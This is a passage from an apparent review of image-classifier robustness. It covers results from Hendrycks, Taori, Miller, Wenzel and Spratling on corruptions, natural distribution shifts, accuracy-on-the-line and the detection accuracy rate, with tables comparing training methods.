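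The claim in the paper's title depends on using a different plain network for each test, one with pooling for transformed digits and one with fully connected layers for overlapping digits. The paper acknowledges that no single plain network beat the capsule network on every test. On transformed digits, a plain network with fully connected layers scored 66.7% and the capsule network scored 75.8%, both with 7×7 kernels. Among these designs, the capsule network would have been a reasonable choice for someone who needed one network for both tasks.

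### From corruptions to size, viewpoint and occlusion

Training that helps with noise and blur helps little with changes in an object's size, viewpoint or visibility. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on 48,000 photographs in which the clothes were all of medium size, partly hidden to a similar degree and seen from similar angles. They then tested the networks on eight sets of photographs, each of which changed one of these attributes or the zoom. They scored the networks by mean average precision, which is high when a network ranks the pictures that contain a garment above those that don't.

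An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on familiar pictures and averaged 55.1 on the eight changed sets. It did worst on small items (39.4) and heavily hidden ones (41.2). Its score also fell, to 51.5, when less of the clothing was hidden than in training, so the sets probably differ in other ways too, such as the mix of garments.

AugMix, which considerably reduces errors on ImageNet-C, raised the average score on the changed sets by 2.2 points and the score on familiar pictures by 2.8. The network had therefore become better at recognising clothes in general, not especially resistant to the changes. Even training that imitates a change helped little. Deleting random rectangles from the training pictures raised the score on heavily hidden clothes by 1.4 points, less than the 2.0 points gained by repainting the pictures in artistic styles, which hides nothing.

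Larger models and training sets improve robustness to a broader range of changes. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2021) introduced a synthetic test that varies an object's size, position and rotation separately. Networks became less sensitive to all three as they and their training sets grew. On existing robustness tests, a large ResNet trained on 13 million images typically made 20% to 30% fewer errors than the same network trained on 1 million images for a tenth as many steps. The reduction was smaller on one set of video frames.

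Djolonga and colleagues also compared 39 models on 23 measures of robustness and found that all the measures ranked the models similarly. This doesn't mean that a remedy for one change will also work for another. Their models differed mainly in size, training data and general training method, so a better model could rank higher on every measure. Most of the measures added little information about the differences between families of models beyond what ordinary ImageNet accuracy provided.

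### From artificial changes to real photographs

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes was a poor predictor of robustness on new photographs. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including 38 corruptions, adversarial attacks and several collections of unaltered pictures. One collection, ImageNetV2, came from repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set. Another, ObjectNet, shows household objects in unusual poses and settings.

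Effective robustness is a model's accuracy beyond what its clean accuracy predicts. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounts for only about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2.

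Robustness to some corruptions, such as Gaussian blur and changes in brightness, predicted robustness on the new photographs better than average robustness over all corruptions did. But training on blurred or brightened pictures did not make models substantially more robust on the new photographs, so the correlation apparently had another cause.

Adversarial training made models' accuracy more stable across neighbouring video frames, but it did not make the models more useful. In a test that requires a model to classify an object correctly in every one of several neighbouring frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on one set of videos. However, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

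Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the general conclusion. They collected 1,000 photographs from Flickr by searching for ImageNet class names plus the word "blurry", and found that methods that help with simulated blur also help with real blur. The table shows how many points two training methods add to a ResNet-50's accuracy or, for clothes, to its mean average precision. The "familiar" columns are for ordinary pictures from the same task.

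| Changed pictures | AugMix, familiar | AugMix, changed | DeepAugment, familiar | DeepAugment, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blur | 1.4 | 11 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Real blur | 1.4 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| Clothes, average of eight changes | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Shop fronts, older camera | 0.6 | 0.6 | −3.3 | −2.6 |
| Shop fronts in France | 0.6 | 1.3 | −3.3 | −2.4 |

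AugMix and DeepAugment help more with changed pictures than with familiar ones when the change is blur or rendition, but hardly at all for the other changes. Blur and renditions alter texture and fine detail, which both methods also alter during training. A French shop front, by contrast, has ordinary texture but an unfamiliar design. The older camera raised an ordinary ResNet-50's error only from 27.2% to 28.6%, so the methods had little extra error to remove.

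Tests on simulated blur overstate how much a method helps with real blur. Together, the two methods reduced errors by 20 points on simulated blur but only 7 points on real blur. The methods ranked in nearly the same order on both, so simulated blur is still useful for choosing between them.

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues also tested the renditions and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for AugMix combined with DeepAugment, which confirms that training on artificial changes can help with some natural ones. ImageNetV2 should contain about as much blur and noise as ImageNet, since its makers repeated the procedure used to build ImageNet. A method that protects against blur and noise therefore has little to correct there, so we should expect a weak correlation.

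Taori and colleagues found that extra training data was the only remedy that helped on several natural changes, though not reliably. The best of their large models reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model, trained on 300 million images, had slightly negative effective robustness.

Extra training data can greatly reduce error on renditions, such as drawings and paintings. Training a large ResNeXt first on about a billion Instagram pictures lowered its error from 57.5% to 24.2%. However, Instagram has many drawings and paintings, so the extra data may have included renditions. Training a ResNet-50 first on a larger version of ImageNet, with about ten times as many labelled pictures, lowered its error only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

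### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues found that their line relating clean accuracy to accuracy on changed images held for neural networks and for much simpler classifiers, such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training image. Training a model for longer, using more images from the same source or adjusting its settings shifted both accuracies but kept the model on the line. A remedy that only raises clean accuracy will therefore seem to carry over to every change for which the line holds.

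Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how the line could arise. Suppose there are two classes whose features vary around the means μ and −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has the accuracy

acc = Φ(θ·μ / (|θ|σ))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Now suppose the new images multiply the mean by α and the spread by γ, and also move the mean a fixed distance in a random direction. With thousands of features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so this movement barely matters. What remains is

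Φ⁻¹(acc_new) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc)

Therefore, if we plot Φ⁻¹ of the two accuracies against each other, every linear classifier lies close to the same line. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 84.1% clean accuracy falls to 75.8%, and one with 97.7% falls to 91.9%.

The derivation assumes that the change is unrelated to the classifier. An attacker who chooses the direction after seeing θ can break the pattern. Training data that contain information about the change can also break it, which fits the results for two CLIP models that were well above the line on several collections of new photographs. On satellite pictures, a classifier trained on CLIP's features did not clearly deviate from the line, perhaps because the web has relatively few such pictures.

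### Why noise can break the pattern

The model may also explain why Gaussian noise is an exception on CIFAR-10. Real images vary much more in some features than in others, while Gaussian noise adds the same amount of variation to every feature.

Suppose one classifier uses a feature with class means of 2 and −2 and a spread of 2, and another uses a feature with class means of 0.5 and −0.5 and a spread of 0.5. Both classify 84.1% of clean inputs correctly. Noise with a spread of 1 raises the two spreads to 2.24 and 1.12, and the accuracies fall to 81.4% and 67.3%, a gap of 14 points. If the noise had instead raised each feature's spread by 50%, both accuracies would have fallen to 74.8%.

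Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by making noise whose variation matched that of CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy explained 93% of the differences in models' accuracy on images with this noise, compared with 44% for ordinary Gaussian noise. Clean accuracy was also a poor predictor for some other corruptions on CIFAR-10, but a better one for many of the same corruptions on ImageNet. The researchers don't explain this difference.

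Tissue slides from a new hospital are an exception among natural changes. Clean accuracy explained only about 40% of the differences between models. Training on slides with randomly altered colours, to imitate differences in staining between hospitals, raised that share to 77% and also raised average accuracy at the new hospital. Training on an artificial change can therefore help with a natural one when researchers know what the natural change looks like.

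Another possible cause is that many of the image patches come from the same few slides. Miller and colleagues tested this by building CIFAR-10 test sets from many altered copies of a few pictures. The models' accuracies followed a line less closely when there were fewer original pictures. A test set of 10,000 altered copies of a few pictures can therefore be much less informative than one of 10,000 different pictures.

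### When accuracy leaves the line

A larger study found that the line is only one of several patterns. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, took nine designs already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks on new tasks. They used 172 pairs of datasets, each with one source for training and another for testing. The relation between accuracy on the two sources took four forms:

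- **A rising line**, for example when networks trained on clip art had to recognise sketches.
- **A vertical line**, where networks with nearly equal accuracy on the first source differed widely on the second. This happened from sketches to photographs.
- **A horizontal line near zero**, where every network failed on the second source, however good it was on the first.
- **No clear relation**, for example between wildlife cameras at two locations.

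Wenzel and colleagues never found a falling line, so choosing the model with the best clean accuracy was never systematically harmful. In the vertical pattern, though, clean accuracy hardly helps to choose a model. This doesn't seem to be because the training task was too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If it were, the same designs should have done best on every new source, but their order seemed largely random from one pair of datasets to the next.

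They also tested each network on 17 kinds of image corruption. The corruption scores closely followed accuracy on clean images, and adding them to clean accuracy did little to improve predictions of accuracy on the second source. Accuracy on a third, real source was the best predictor and added useful information to clean accuracy. Corruption scores helped more for networks trained on artificial pictures and tested on real ones than for the reverse.

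This is consistent with both sides of the earlier dispute. A test with simulated blur can predict which network will handle real blur, but it can't be expected to predict which network trained on sketches will recognise a photograph.

### One score for five demands

Spratling tests how well classifiers recognise known classes and reject unknown ones, using five kinds of image: clean images, corrupted images, adversarial images, images of unknown objects, and unrecognisable images such as scrambled pixels or random blobs. The corruptions include geometric changes and superimposed patterns as well as noise and blur.

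He uses one measure for all five, the detection accuracy rate. The classifier rejects an image if its highest softmax probability is below a threshold, which Spratling sets so that it accepts 95% of the clean images it labels correctly. The same threshold then applies to every kind of image. For known classes,

DAR = (images accepted and labelled correctly + images rejected that it would have mislabelled) / all images

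For unknown objects and unrecognisable pictures, every rejection counts as correct.

Suppose a classifier would label 600 of 1,000 foggy pictures correctly. It accepts 480 of those 600 and rejects 240 of the 400 it would get wrong. Its accuracy without rejection is 60%, but its detection accuracy rate is (480 + 240)/1,000 = 72%.

Spratling first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in five ways, so that only the training differed. PixMix blends training pictures with complex patterns such as fractals, and RegMixup is a variant of Mixup. The table gives the detection accuracy rate in per cent.

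| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Unknown objects | Unrecognisable | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 63.0 |
| Noise | 89.2 | 84.9 | 29.6 | 51.9 | 56.3 | 62.4 |
| Adversarial | 85.5 | 80.3 | 68.6 | 49.8 | 13.3 | 59.5 |
| PixMix | 92.9 | 85.4 | 5.6 | 88.0 | 99.7 | 74.3 |
| RegMixup | 93.3 | 82.2 | 14.8 | 69.4 | 90.0 | 69.9 |

Training on noise helps with corruptions and attacks but makes the network more likely to label an unknown object instead of rejecting it. Adversarial training has the same drawback and also makes the network accept most of the unrecognisable pictures. PixMix helps with both corruptions and unknown images, so making a network more tolerant of altered pictures need not make it worse at rejecting unknown ones. However, PixMix offers almost no protection against attacks.

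Spratling also tested models that ranked highly on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness to attacks and corruptions. These are some of the results.

| Model and main training goal | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Unknown objects | Unrecognisable | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 94.2 | 86.6 | 40.8 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10, attacks with limited total change | 93.5 | 88.7 | 82.8 | 73.5 | 48.5 | 77.4 |
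| CIFAR-10, attacks with limited change per pixel | 92.0 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 59.3 | 21.2 | 69.1 |
| ImageNet, corruptions (DeiT) | 85.8 | 74.7 | 32.1 | 46.5 | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| ImageNet, attacks (ConvNeXt) | 79.8 | 79.3 | 76.1 | 46.7 | 99.0 | 76.2 |

The highest mean for any model he tested was 77.4%. In these large models, adversarial training seems to go together with good results on corrupted images. The ConvNeXt scores higher on these images than the DeiT, which was trained to handle them, but the ConvNeXt has more than twice as many parameters, so adversarial training may not be the reason. In the controlled comparison above, adversarial training did not improve the corruption score.

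Unrecognisable pictures can cause failures without being designed for a particular network. The leading CIFAR-100 model for resisting attacks accepted and labelled about 94% of them, so an attacker who only wanted to cause wrong answers could use random images.

### What the average conceals

The mean gives the five kinds of image equal weight, which may not suit a particular use. Among the CIFAR-10 models, the one trained against attacks with a limited total change has the highest mean. If a factory's camera faces no attackers, we can leave out the adversarial column. That model's mean is then 76.1%, lower than the 80.2% of the model trained for corruptions.

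Within each column, the measure also counts both classifying images correctly and rejecting images the model would misclassify. RegMixup scored 14.8% on adversarial images, nearly all of it from such rejections, although its ordinary accuracy on them was 0%. Rejection is useful when a person can examine the rejected images, but much less useful when a machine has to act on every image.

The results also depend on the threshold. When Spratling set it to accept 99% of correctly labelled clean images, the mean fell for every training method in the CIFAR-10 comparison. PixMix still ranked first, but ordinary training fell from third to last. He considers the rankings under the two thresholds similar, which is true of the top two methods.

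Opposite effects can cancel out even within the score for one kind of image. Spratling's corrupted digits come from MNIST-C, which includes both sheared digits and digits with lines drawn across them. A change in design could improve results on the first and worsen them on the second without changing the average.
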